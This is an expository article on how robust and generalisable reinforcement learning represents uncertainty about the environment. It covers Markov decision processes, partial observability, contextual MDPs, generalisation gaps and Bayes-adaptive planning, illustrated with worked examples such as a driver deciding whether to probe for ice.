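# How robust and generalisable reinforcement learning represents uncertainty about the environment

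## Markov decision processes and what can change between training and use

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Training usually takes place somewhere cheap and safe, such as a simulator or a fixed collection of game levels. The agent then has to work somewhere else, such as on a physical robot, in a city it has never driven through, or on a level that did not exist during training. Robust and generalisable reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the agent performing well in the new setting.

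Every method for training an agent to handle new environments must assume something about which environments the agent might meet. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is easy to construct families of environments in which nothing learned in training carries over to the new cases, unless the designer already knows a good deal about those cases.

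### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds one from five ingredients:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $r(s,a,s')$;
- a starting distribution $p_0$ over states.

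"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Two agents that reach the same state by different routes and then take the same action have the same probabilities of moving to each next state.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its most general form, it maps everything the agent has observed so far to probabilities over actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a stationary deterministic policy always gives the same action for a given state.

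One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the total reward along it is the return. When a run may go on for ever the sum can be infinite, so the usual practice is to discount it:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that a run continues after each step. If the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected length of a run is ten steps.

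The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. It obeys a recursion: the value of a state is the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. For the best possible policy the recursion becomes

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr].$$

Value iteration solves this equation by repeated updates. It starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the new values, stopping once no value changes by more than some small $\varepsilon$. The policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state then falls short of the optimum by less than $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Kaelbling and colleagues credit Howard with showing that there is always a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.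 An agent in an MDP that the designer knows completely can therefore act optimally without memory or randomness.

### The nominal environment

The assumption of complete knowledge matters a lot, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. The example has a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. The agent always returns to the start from the good or the bad state, so its only choice is at the start. Action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise, while action $a_2$ reverses these probabilities. Always choosing $a_1$ has value $\gamma p/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is about $4.74p$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

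Suppose the designer estimates $p = 0.8$. Then $a_1$ is worth 3.79 and $a_2$ is worth 0.95, so value iteration picks $a_1$. If $p$ is really 0.3, that policy returns 1.42, while the other would have returned 3.32. The agent loses more than half of the return it could have had because the estimate of $p$ was wrong, even though the calculation was correct.

The environment with $p = 0.8$ is the nominal environment, meaning the designer's single best estimate of the real one. Grand-Clément uses "nominal" for classical MDPs in general, to distinguish them from robust ones. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common testing protocol as "nominal training followed by shifted evaluation", which means training an agent under the expected conditions and then measuring its performance under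 different ones.

### Partial observability, and why memory helps

In an MDP the agent always sees the state, but real sensors rarely provide it in full. Kaelbling and colleagues open with the example of a robot in an office building, to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and a T-junction like an L-junction. They model this as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which is an MDP together with a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The states are still Markov, but the observations aren't, so the latest observation no longer contains all the useful information in the history.

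Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that there is no limit to how much an agent can lose by ignoring the history, even when it confuses just two states. In their example, the two states look identical to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The actions swap roles between the two states.

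An agent that can see the state collects $R$ at every step, while an agent that always takes the same action for the same observation at best collects $R$ once and then $-R$ at every later step. Their returns then differ by $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases. For $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 10 and $-8$. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability at each step raises the expected return from $-8$ to 0. Alternating the two actions returns at least 8 and only requires the agent to remember its last action.

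The systematic version of this memory is a belief state, a probability distribution over the states that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is proportional to the chance of seeing $o$ in $s'$ times the chance of having reached $s'$ given the old belief. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent is in a row of four squares. It can recognise the goal, square three, but the other squares look alike, and it starts with a probability of one third on each of those. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably past the goal, at the far wall. A correctly computed belief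 contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so the problem is Markov again when beliefs replace states.

Beliefs also let an agent work out how much information is worth. In the tiger problem, from the same paper, one of two doors hides a tiger (−100) and the other a reward (+10). Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected reward of −45. With a single decision left, opening beats listening only when the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, and hearing it once makes the agent only 85% sure. In the long-run version, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five. The agent listens because listening raises its expected return, without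 any separate instruction to gather information.

Modern agents seldom compute beliefs exactly. Instead, they feed the history to a neural network, which learns what to keep. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works on tasks such as a version of Battleship in which the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, so it must remember where it has fired. On every task in the suite, the three learning algorithms with memory beat an agent that saw only the current observation but fell short of one that saw more of the state.

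That is decent evidence that memory does what the theory predicts, but the same paper reports a problem with an older family of tests, in which simulated walking bodies lose some of their sensor readings. In several of these tests, networks with memory and partial readings outscored memoryless networks with full readings. Recovering the missing readings can't help more than having them, so some of the gain must have come from the type of network.

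*Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) proposes two quantities to separate the effect of partial observability from the effect of memory. The observability gap is the return that an agent with memory loses when it has to infer the state instead of seeing it. The memory bias is the change in return from giving an agent memory on a fully observable task.

Partial observability matters for generalisation because an agent may not know which of several environments it is in. Its problem is then partially observed, even if it sees every object around it. Kirk and colleagues therefore let policies depend on the whole history, so that an agent can adapt as it goes.

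### Which part of the interaction changes

"The environment was different" is a vague complaint. Wibowo and colleagues make it precise by writing out the probability of a single step of interaction, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$:

$$p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

Each factor has its own mechanism, which can change independently of the others. The first factor matters only at the start of an episode, since later states come from the transitions. Wibowo and colleagues construct a change to each of the five components in a grid world where the agent walks around obstacles to a goal.

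| Component | What it governs | Change in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Where an episode begins and how the scene is laid out | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observations | How a given state appears to the agent | The agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes |
| Execution of the policy | How the learned policy turns into actions | The scores behind each choice are rounded to coarse steps |
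| Transitions | What follows from an action | Obstacles that stood still move by one cell per step |
| Rewards | What an outcome pays | Reaching the goal pays 1 instead of 10, and hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10 |

The execution of the policy is the only one of these that can change without any difference in the outside world. For example, when an engineer compresses a network to fit a smaller chip, the same learned policy acts a little differently.

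Kirk and colleagues illustrate the other four with driving. A new location changes the starting states, weather and light change the observations, the road surface changes the transitions, and a new destination changes the rewards. Wibowo and colleagues would classify some of these differently. They would assign weather that holds for the whole episode to the starting states, because it is part of the scene at the start, and would count only a change in the camera itself under observations. Neither classification is wrong, because the label depends on what one chooses to put into the state, so it helps to check what a paper varied before trusting its name for the variation.

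Under this definition, some differences in the data do not count as a shift. If obstacles move one cell per step under the same fixed rule in training and in use, the scene changes at every step while the mechanism stays the same. There is also no shift when an agent visits new states because it has learned a better policy.

Conversely, a real shift may not change what the agent sees. Suppose an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7. Then that probability drops to 0.3 and, at the same time, its camera image becomes mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. It can notice the change only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

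Wibowo and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming robustness should name the components they varied in the test. A policy that works from new starting positions may still fail when someone bumps the camera.

### When it changes

When a change happens is a separate question from which component changes. The mechanism may differ between training and use, so that the agent faces an environment unlike those it trained in, which Wibowo and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalisation. They use the term non-stationarity when the mechanism changes during the interaction, as when the road freezes halfway through a drive. Both can happen together.

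An agent may well adapt during use to a change that happened before use began. For example, a network with memory can explore an unfamiliar maze and then exploit what it found, even though its parameters are frozen. This is still a change between training and use, because the maze is new to the agent but does not change once the agent is in it. In Kirk and colleagues' formalism, the context (the variable that picks out the environment) also stays fixed within an episode. This simplifies the problem substantially, because whatever the agent learns about its environment early in an episode remains true until the end.

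### How to represent what the designer does not know

The designer who took $p$ to be 0.8 may be unsure of that value. There are several ways to represent this uncertainty, and the field's methods differ mainly in which one they use.

The designer can put one probability distribution over the possible environments, for example one where $p$ is 0.8 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. Alternatively, the designer can specify only a set of possible values, such as $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, without probabilities; in robust MDPs this is called an uncertainty set. A designer who trusts the probabilities only roughly can use a set of distributions, such as all those that give $p = 0.8$ a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. The designer can also use a training procedure that selects which environments the agent practises in and changes the mix as the agent improves. Kirk and colleagues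 allow such a procedure in their formalism, provided it draws only from the fixed collection of training environments.

These representations require the designer to claim different amounts of knowledge, and they support different calculations. The designer can calculate an average from a distribution. A set alone has a worst case but no average, because it doesn't specify how often each member occurs.

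### The road example

A problem with two environments and three options is enough to illustrate the representations. An agent has to drive to a destination. The road is either dry or icy for the whole episode, and the agent is not told which.

The short road returns 10 if dry and 0 if icy. The long road returns 6 in either condition. The agent can also probe the surface first, for a reward of −1, and then take whichever road is better. Rewards are not discounted. Probing works like listening in the tiger problem, except that the answer is always correct. If the surface is dry, the agent takes the short road and ends with 10 − 1 = 9. If it is icy, the agent takes the long road and ends with 6 − 1 = 5.

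| Policy | Return if dry | Return if icy |
|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 | 0 |
| Long road | 6 | 6 |
| Probe, then take the better road | 9 | 5 |

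## The contextual Markov decision process

Which of the three driving policies is best depends on how often the road is icy, which the table doesn't specify. A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) can represent this frequency. A CMDP is a family of MDPs indexed by a context, whose value selects one MDP for each episode. Most versions also include a probability distribution over contexts. In the road example, the context is either dry or icy.

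### The definition

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the model with website visitors in mind. A visitor's age, location and device affect which pages and adverts they respond to. These facts stay the same for a whole visit, and the website often does not know them. If they were added to the state, the enlarged MDP would consist of separate pieces with no transitions between them, so it is more compact to keep one model per context. The original CMDP is therefore a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ assigns to each context $c$ in $C$ an MDP with its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. All of these MDPs share the states $S$ and the actions $A$.

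The original CMDP has no distribution over contexts. It allows the context to be selected at random, adversarially or in any other way, so it represents the designer's uncertainty only as a set of possible contexts.

Kirk and colleagues add the distribution, and they do put the context into the state, because this turns a CMDP into a special kind of POMDP:

$$(S, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s\mid c), p(c)).$$

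The full state is now a pair $(s,c)$ of an underlying state and a context. The rewards $R$ and transitions $T$ may depend on both parts. The function $\phi$ turns the pair into an observation in $O$, $p(s\mid c)$ is the starting distribution in context $c$, and $p(c)$ is the context distribution. Since the context stays fixed within an episode, the transitions must satisfy

$$T\bigl((s',c')\mid(s,c),a\bigr)=0 \quad\text{whenever } c'\neq c.$$

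Whether the agent knows the context depends on $\phi$. If the observation includes $c$, the context is observed, and otherwise it is hidden.

The standard example is Procgen, OpenAI's suite of simple video games. A program generates each level from a number called the level seed. Each game is a CMDP whose context is the seed. The seed determines what the level contains and how it looks, while the available actions stay the same.

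### Training contexts, test contexts and the objective

To study generalisation, the designer picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts from $C$. Restricting a CMDP to a subset means giving every context outside it probability zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The task that Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer is then to produce a policy by interacting only with the training contexts, within a fixed budget of steps or episodes, so as to maximise

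$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\bigl[G_c(\pi)\bigr],$$

where $G_c(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. "Zero-shot" rules out any further training in the test contexts. The policy may still adapt within an episode, but it carries nothing over to the next one.

In the usual Procgen protocol, the agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed seeds. The test draws from all seeds with equal probability, so nearly every test level is new to the agent.

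The generalisation gap compares the two averages:

$$\text{gap}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{train}}}\bigl[G_c(\pi)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_{\text{test}}}\bigl[G_c(\pi)\bigr].$$

The road example fits this scheme if each context is one morning, on which the road is either dry or icy. Suppose 10% of the training mornings are icy, and the agent then works in a colder region where 60% are.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in the test | Generalisation gap |
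|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Long road | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Probe, then take the better road | 8.6 | 6.6 | 2 |

With ice on 10% of mornings, as in training, the short road has an expected return of $0.9\times10=9$, compared with $0.9\times9+0.1\times5=8.6$ for probing. In the colder region, the short road returns 4 on average and probing returns 6.6. The short road is best when less than about 17% of mornings are icy, probing is best between 17% and 75%, and the long road is best above 75%. An agent trained with 10% ice therefore has the wrong policy wherever more than 17% of mornings are icy.

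The table also shows that a small gap does not guarantee good performance. The long road has a gap of zero but returns less in the test than probing. A policy that never leaves the garage and returns 0 everywhere also has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about an agent that acts at random, and add that the gap means little when the test contexts are easier or harder than the training ones. If training had 60% ice and the test 10%, probing would have a gap of −2 simply because ice is rarer in the test.

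The test return equals the training return minus the generalisation gap, so a method that lowers the training return and the gap by the same amount leaves the test return unchanged. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by test return. They would use the gap to compare methods with similar test returns, or when it matters more for performance in deployment to stay close to what the designer measured than to be high.

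### How the test contexts relate to the training contexts

In Procgen, the training seeds are a random sample from the same distribution as the test seeds. In other problems, the training and test contexts often differ more. When an engineer trains a robot in a simulator, for example, none of the training contexts is the real world. The road example lies between these two cases, because the colder region has the same kinds of morning in different proportions. A morning with a flooded road would be a new kind, and the table has no returns for it.

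When contexts are physical quantities, we can describe more exactly how a test context differs from the training contexts. Suppose a robot trains on floors with friction between 0.2 and 0.8, carrying loads of up to 10 kg, in all combinations. A test with friction 0.5 and a 5 kg load is interpolation, while a test with friction 0.9 is extrapolation. Suppose instead that training varied friction only with the robot unloaded, and varied load only on a floor with friction 0.8. A test with friction 0.5 and a 4 kg load then combines two values that each appeared in training, but never together, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation.

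Level seeds do not allow such distinctions, because seed 41 is no more like seed 42 than it is like seed 9,000. An experimenter can only decide how many seeds to train on, so no one can tell from a poor test score on Procgen which kind of novelty the agent failed to handle. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 21 generate at least some of their content from seeds. Starting states vary in 42 of the 55 and transitions in only 19, so by that count the field's benchmarks are better at measuring how agents cope with new layouts than with new physics.

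Versions of the problem also differ in how often each training context comes up. In the basic problem, the training distribution sets the frequencies. In the controllable version, the learning algorithm sets them, but only for contexts in the training set. In the driving example, the algorithm could practise on icy mornings 60% of the time and would then learn to probe. It could not practise on a flooded road, because the training set doesn't include one. It would also need some other way to determine whether 60% is the right frequency.

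### When the agent can see the context

An agent that knows the condition of the road takes the short road when it is dry and the long road when it is icy. It averages 9.6 in training and 7.6 in the test, higher than every policy in the table. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) generalises this observation. If two contexts share a state but have different best actions there, no policy that depends only on the state can be optimal in both. A policy that is optimal in every context is therefore guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input.

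To measure the loss, they define the optimality gap as the best achievable return in a context minus the policy's return there, averaged over test contexts. With 60% ice, the gap is 3.6 for the short road, 1.6 for the long road and 1 for probing. Unlike the generalisation gap, it reveals the long road's shortfall. Its drawback is that it requires knowing the best achievable return, which Benjamins and colleagues approximate by training a separate agent for every context.

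The theorem does not specify how large the loss is. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues use a simple example to show that it can range from tiny to severe. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and gets a reward for entering a circle whose position depends on the context. If all the possible circles share a region, an agent that cannot observe the context can walk straight there and lose almost nothing. If the circles lie in different directions, it has to visit them in turn, and with discounting its return can be an arbitrarily small share of what an agent that observes the context gets.

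Both situations occur in experiments. Benjamins and colleagues built CARL, a library that exposes 145 quantities in familiar test environments, such as gravity, friction and mass, as contexts. Of these, 99% affect the transitions. In one experiment, they trained an agent to swing up a pendulum under the default settings and then rescaled one setting at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changes to the range of starting angles hardly mattered, but changes to gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step caused serious failures.

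Training on varied contexts did not solve the problem. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a single agent trained on 64 pole lengths without knowing which one it had finished about 40% fewer episodes than agents trained on one length each. This gap has two possible causes that the comparison does not separate, because the general agent did not know the pole length and also had to learn 64 tasks with one network.

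A cleaner test is to compare otherwise identical agents with and without the context. Benjamins and colleagues did this by appending the context to the informed agent's observations. For a walking figure in a medium of varying viscosity, the context made learning faster and more stable and raised the final return. For pendulums of varying length, it made no clear difference on average, and the uninformed agent was far better on some of the test lengths. When both gravity and pole length varied in CartPole, the uninformed agent did much better overall. They suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out, so that a single behaviour works for most combinations and the extra inputs only distract the agent, but they did not test this explanation. Neither type of agent managed combinatorial interpolation reliably.

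More information can make an agent do worse, even though decision theory says it could ignore the extra input, because a neural network has to learn to ignore it. Beukman and colleagues showed this in a CartPole experiment where pole length was the only part of the environment that varied. They added up to 100 irrelevant numbers to the context, all set to 1 during training and 0 during testing. The agent that received state and context side by side came close to the maximum return with no irrelevant numbers, but did much worse with 20. Training had not penalised the network for relying on these numbers, since they had always been constant.

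Their remedy, the Decision Adapter, uses a second network to read the context and produce the weights of a small module inside the main network. The context therefore changes how the agent processes the state instead of being added to the state. An agent with this design given 100 irrelevant numbers outperformed the simpler design given 20. The pattern was similar for a simulated four-legged robot whose mass varied.

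The same paper describes a task in which the agent must know the context to succeed. The agent has to hold a quantity near zero by pushing on it, and the context multiplies the push, so a push to the right moves the quantity right when the context is 5 and left when it is −5. After training on the values −5, −1, 1 and 5, agents without the context failed over the test range from −10 to 10. Several designs that used the context did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, including beyond ±5. However, its performance fell when the context was noisy or wrong, and it generalised poorly when the training contexts were too similar.

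### Working out the context from experience

In practice the context is often hidden. For example, an engineer sets the friction in a simulator, but a robot isn't told the friction of a real floor. The agent then has to estimate the context from what happens when it acts. Some methods train a network on simulated episodes, where the true context is available, to predict it from recent observations and actions. Others let a network learn its own summary of the episode so far, without ever seeing a true context. Beukman and colleagues mention that both kinds of method would combine naturally with their design, which takes the true context as given.

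Hallak and colleagues set out an early method for the case where neither the models nor the contexts are known, except that there are $K$ of them. It has four steps:

1. Sort all past episodes into $K$ clusters according to how the environment behaved in them, and estimate one model from each cluster.
2. In a new episode, explore for a while.
3. Assign the episode to the model that fits its first part best.
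4. For the rest of the episode, follow the best policy for that model.

In a test on 100 episodes from a CMDP with five contexts, 100 states and two actions, the clustering step failed completely for episodes shorter than about 4,000 steps and succeeded almost every time at 8,000. Adding more episodes did not help when they were too short. With 200 combinations of state and action, 4,000 steps give about 20 visits to each, from which the method has to estimate probabilities for 100 possible next states. Few website visits last 4,000 steps. In the road example, one probe is enough because the designer already knows which measurement separates the contexts.

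Even with perfect models, the agent loses some reward to exploration because it has to identify the context afresh in each episode. Its total loss relative to an agent that knows the context therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The probing driver, for example, loses exactly 1 every morning. How long to explore depends on how likely each context is to begin with. An agent that has a distribution over contexts can work out how long to explore by updating its beliefs, as the next section explains. When episodes are too short to identify the context at all, Hallak and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance.

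### Why unseen contexts need further assumptions

Nothing in the definition of a CMDP connects one context to another. Suppose that each level has two doors with a prize of 1 behind one of them, and that the designer chose the winning door for each seed by tossing a coin. The agent sees the seed and opens one door. After training on 200 seeds, it can achieve a return of 1 on each. On a new seed, every policy has an expected return of 0.5, even though the training and test seeds come from the same distribution and the agent observes the context. Kirk and colleagues expect that something like the no-free-lunch theorems holds for the whole class of problems, so that a method that does better on some families of environments does worse on others.

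Guarantees therefore require additional structure. In a block MDP, the observations may be rich, such as camera images, but they come from a much smaller set of underlying states, and each observation belongs to only one of those states. An agent that recovers the underlying states can ignore everything else in the image. Some guarantees for exploration depend on the number of underlying states instead of the number of possible images. This structure helps with new contexts that change only the irrelevant part of the image, such as the background, but not with contexts that change the transitions.

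In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and the next value of each depends on the current values of only a few. If there are ten variables with two possible values each, and each depends on two variables, the transition model has 40 probabilities for every action. Without the factored structure, it has over a million, one for each pair of the 1,024 states. The factored model can also predict what follows combinations of values that never occurred in training, as combinatorial interpolation requires. Kirk and colleagues consider this structure promising and under-used for generalisation.

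Smoothness is the assumption that similar contexts have similar MDPs. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, have medical treatment in mind. The context is what a doctor measures before treatment begins, and patients with similar measurements should respond in similar ways. Formally, for contexts $c_1$ and $c_2$ at distance $d(c_1,c_2)$,

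$$\sum_{s'}\bigl|p^{c_1}(s'\mid s,a)-p^{c_2}(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\le L_p\,d(c_1,c_2),$$

and a similar inequality with a constant $L_r$ holds for the rewards. Their algorithm divides the context space into small balls and treats all patients in a ball as though they had the same MDP. It pools their data, and within each ball it acts as if anything it has not tried often enough were highly rewarding, which makes it explore. With high probability, the number of episodes in which it falls short of the optimum by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most roughly proportional to the number of balls.

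That number can be huge. The balls need a radius of $\varepsilon/(8HL_p)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, or less if the rewards vary quickly. For ten steps, $L_p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ (with rewards between 0 and 1, averaged over the episode), the radius is 0.00125. If the distance between patients is their largest difference on any measurement, covering one measurement on a scale from 0 to 1 takes 400 balls, covering two takes 160,000 and covering three takes 64 million. Modi and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are smooth CMDPs in which the number of poor episodes grows at least in proportion to the number of balls needed to cover the space. Their proof places unrelated problems, like the coin tosses behind the doors, at contexts just far enough apart to satisfy the smoothness condition.

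Under a stronger assumption, the number of poor episodes no longer grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Suppose each patient's transitions and rewards are a weighted average of those of $d$ unknown basic MDPs, with the patient's context determining the weights. Every episode then provides information about the same $d$ MDPs, whichever patient it came from.

These results concern an agent that keeps learning as patients arrive. They bound the number of patients who are treated poorly, but they don't guarantee that the first patient of a new kind will be treated well.

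### The context-enhanced Bellman equation

*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses smoothness to address the zero-shot problem when there is only one training context, $c_0$. The agent observes the context and is also given the rates at which the transitions and rewards change as the context moves away from $c_0$. An engineer who has the equations of motion can calculate these rates.

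The derivation starts from the function $Q(s,a,c)$, the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and context $c$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a,c)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[R^c(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s',c)}\,Q(s',a',c)\Bigr].$$

The agent has data on the rewards $R^c$ and the next states $s'$ only for $c=c_0$. For nearby contexts, the method replaces both by straight-line approximations. If the transitions are deterministic, with next state $f^c(s,a)$, and $\Delta=c-c_0$, then

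$$f^c\approx f^{c_0}+\partial_c f^{c_0}\,\Delta,$$

$$R^c\approx R^{c_0}+\partial_c R^{c_0}\,\Delta+\partial_{s'}R^{c_0}\,\partial_c f^{c_0}\,\Delta.$$

The last term arises because the context changes the next state, and the reward depends on the next state. Substituting these approximations into the Bellman equation gives the context-enhanced Bellman equation.

One of the paper's test environments, reduced here to one dimension, shows the size of the error. The next state is $s+a+c$ and the reward is the next state times $c$. In the training context $c_0=0.5$, the agent takes action 0.2 in state 1, so it arrives at 1.7 and gets a reward of 0.85. For $c=0.7$, the approximation moves the next state to 1.9, which is exactly right. It gives a reward of $0.85+1.7\times0.2+0.5\times0.2=1.29$, while the true value is $1.9\times0.7=1.33$. The error is 0.04, or $\Delta^2$. For $c=0.6$ it would be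 0.01.

Chapman and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the error in $Q$ as a whole is also at most a constant times $\Delta^2$. Pooling nearby contexts, as in the method of balls, has an error proportional to the distance itself. They also prove that if the two versions of $Q$ never differ by more than $\delta$, then a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for the approximate problem is within $2\delta+2\varepsilon$ of the optimum for the real one.

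The conditions are strict, however. Small errors in the next state can grow over later steps, and the proof requires the discount factor to shrink them faster than the dynamics and the policy enlarge them. Even when the next state is simply $s+a+c$, a discount factor of 0.99 satisfies this condition only if the policy changes its action by at most about 0.01 per unit change in the state. Useful controllers react much more strongly than that, so in practice the support for the method comes from the experiments.

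In a small grid world where the agent may slip off a cliff, Chapman and colleagues could solve both equations exactly, and the error grew with the square of the distance, as predicted. For larger problems, they used the equation to make extra training data. The algorithm takes a recorded step, picks a random nearby context, corrects the reward and the next state with the formulas above, and trains on the corrected step as though it had come from the new context. They compared this with ordinary training on the one context and with training in a simulator that actually runs the nearby contexts, which one would expect to set an upper limit on performance.

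The method came close to that limit and sometimes passed it. In the two-dimensional version of the environment above, it matched the simulator and was far better than ordinary training. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and target positions, both the method and the simulator beat ordinary training, and the method did much better than the simulator for the most extreme targets. A simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed performed almost as well at speeds between 0 and 2 as at its training speed. Above 2.6, ordinary training was best. On a four-legged robot that had to run in a given direction, the method mostly matched the simulator but did worse for some directions.

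In the cheetah and four-legged robot tasks, the context changes only the reward, so the evidence that the method works under changed physics comes from the simpler tasks. The practical version also requires deterministic transitions and an observed context. The biggest requirement is knowing the rates of change, because someone who can calculate them usually has a simulator and could run the nearby contexts directly. The method is most useful where running them is expensive, for example when each new context means building another robot.

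## Bayesian beliefs over environments and the epistemic POMDP

A prior over environments is a more general way than smoothness to connect the contexts an agent has seen with those it has not. The prior is a probability distribution over possible environments before the agent has any evidence from the real one. The agent updates it with Bayes' rule, so experience in some contexts informs predictions about others. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016) gives two main reasons for this approach. The designer can put existing knowledge into the prior, and the agent can choose between exploring and collecting reward based on how uncertain it still is.

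### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

In the tiger problem, the agent knew how the world worked and was unsure only which door hid the tiger. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities or rewards themselves. It starts with a prior $b_0$ over MDPs and updates it after every step. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$, the new probability of each candidate $M$ is

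$$b'(M)\;\propto\; b(M)\,P_M(s,a,s').$$

The pair $(s,b)$ then serves as the state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this pair a hyperstate and notes that the usual Bellman equations hold for it. For an agent that knows the rewards and is unsure only of the transitions, the equation is

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P_b(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s',b')\bigr],$$

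where $P_b$ is the average of the candidates' transition probabilities, weighted by the current belief. A policy that solves the equation is Bayes-optimal, which means that no other policy has a higher expected return under the prior. The next belief $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent learns from it.

Suppose the driver's prior probability of ice is 0.3. The expected return is $0.7\times10+0.3\times0=7$ for the short road, 6 for the long road, and $0.7\times9+0.3\times5=7.8$ for probing. Probing has the highest expected return, although it is not the best policy in either environment.

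Two popular shortcuts fail here. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment from its belief and follows the best policy for that environment. The driver would take the short road with probability 0.7 and the long road with probability 0.3, for an expected return of 6.7, and would never probe. The other shortcut is to hold the belief fixed while planning, which *EUBRL* (2025) calls the "mean MDP". The planner then assumes that the driver will still be 30% sure of ice after probing, so probing seems to lower the return by 1 and achieve nothing. It picks the short road, for an expected return of 7. Both shortcuts make more sense over many episodes, when the agent learns about the environment anyway as it acts.

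The value of probing also depends on its accuracy. If the probe is right 90% of the time, a reading of "icy" raises the probability of ice from 0.30 to 0.79, and a reading of "dry" lowers it to about 0.05. Following the reading then gives an average return of 7.34. If the accuracy is below about 83%, the driver does better by taking the short road without probing.

When the candidates are all possible values of a transition probability, the belief is usually stored as a set of counts. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes this method, which uses a Dirichlet distribution. The counts record both the designer's estimate and how firmly the designer holds it. For example, counts of 8 good and 2 bad outcomes represent the designer's estimate that an action leads to the good state with probability 0.8, but so do counts of 80 and 20. One more bad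 outcome lowers the estimate to $8/11\approx0.73$ with the smaller counts, but only to $80/101\approx0.79$ with the larger ones.

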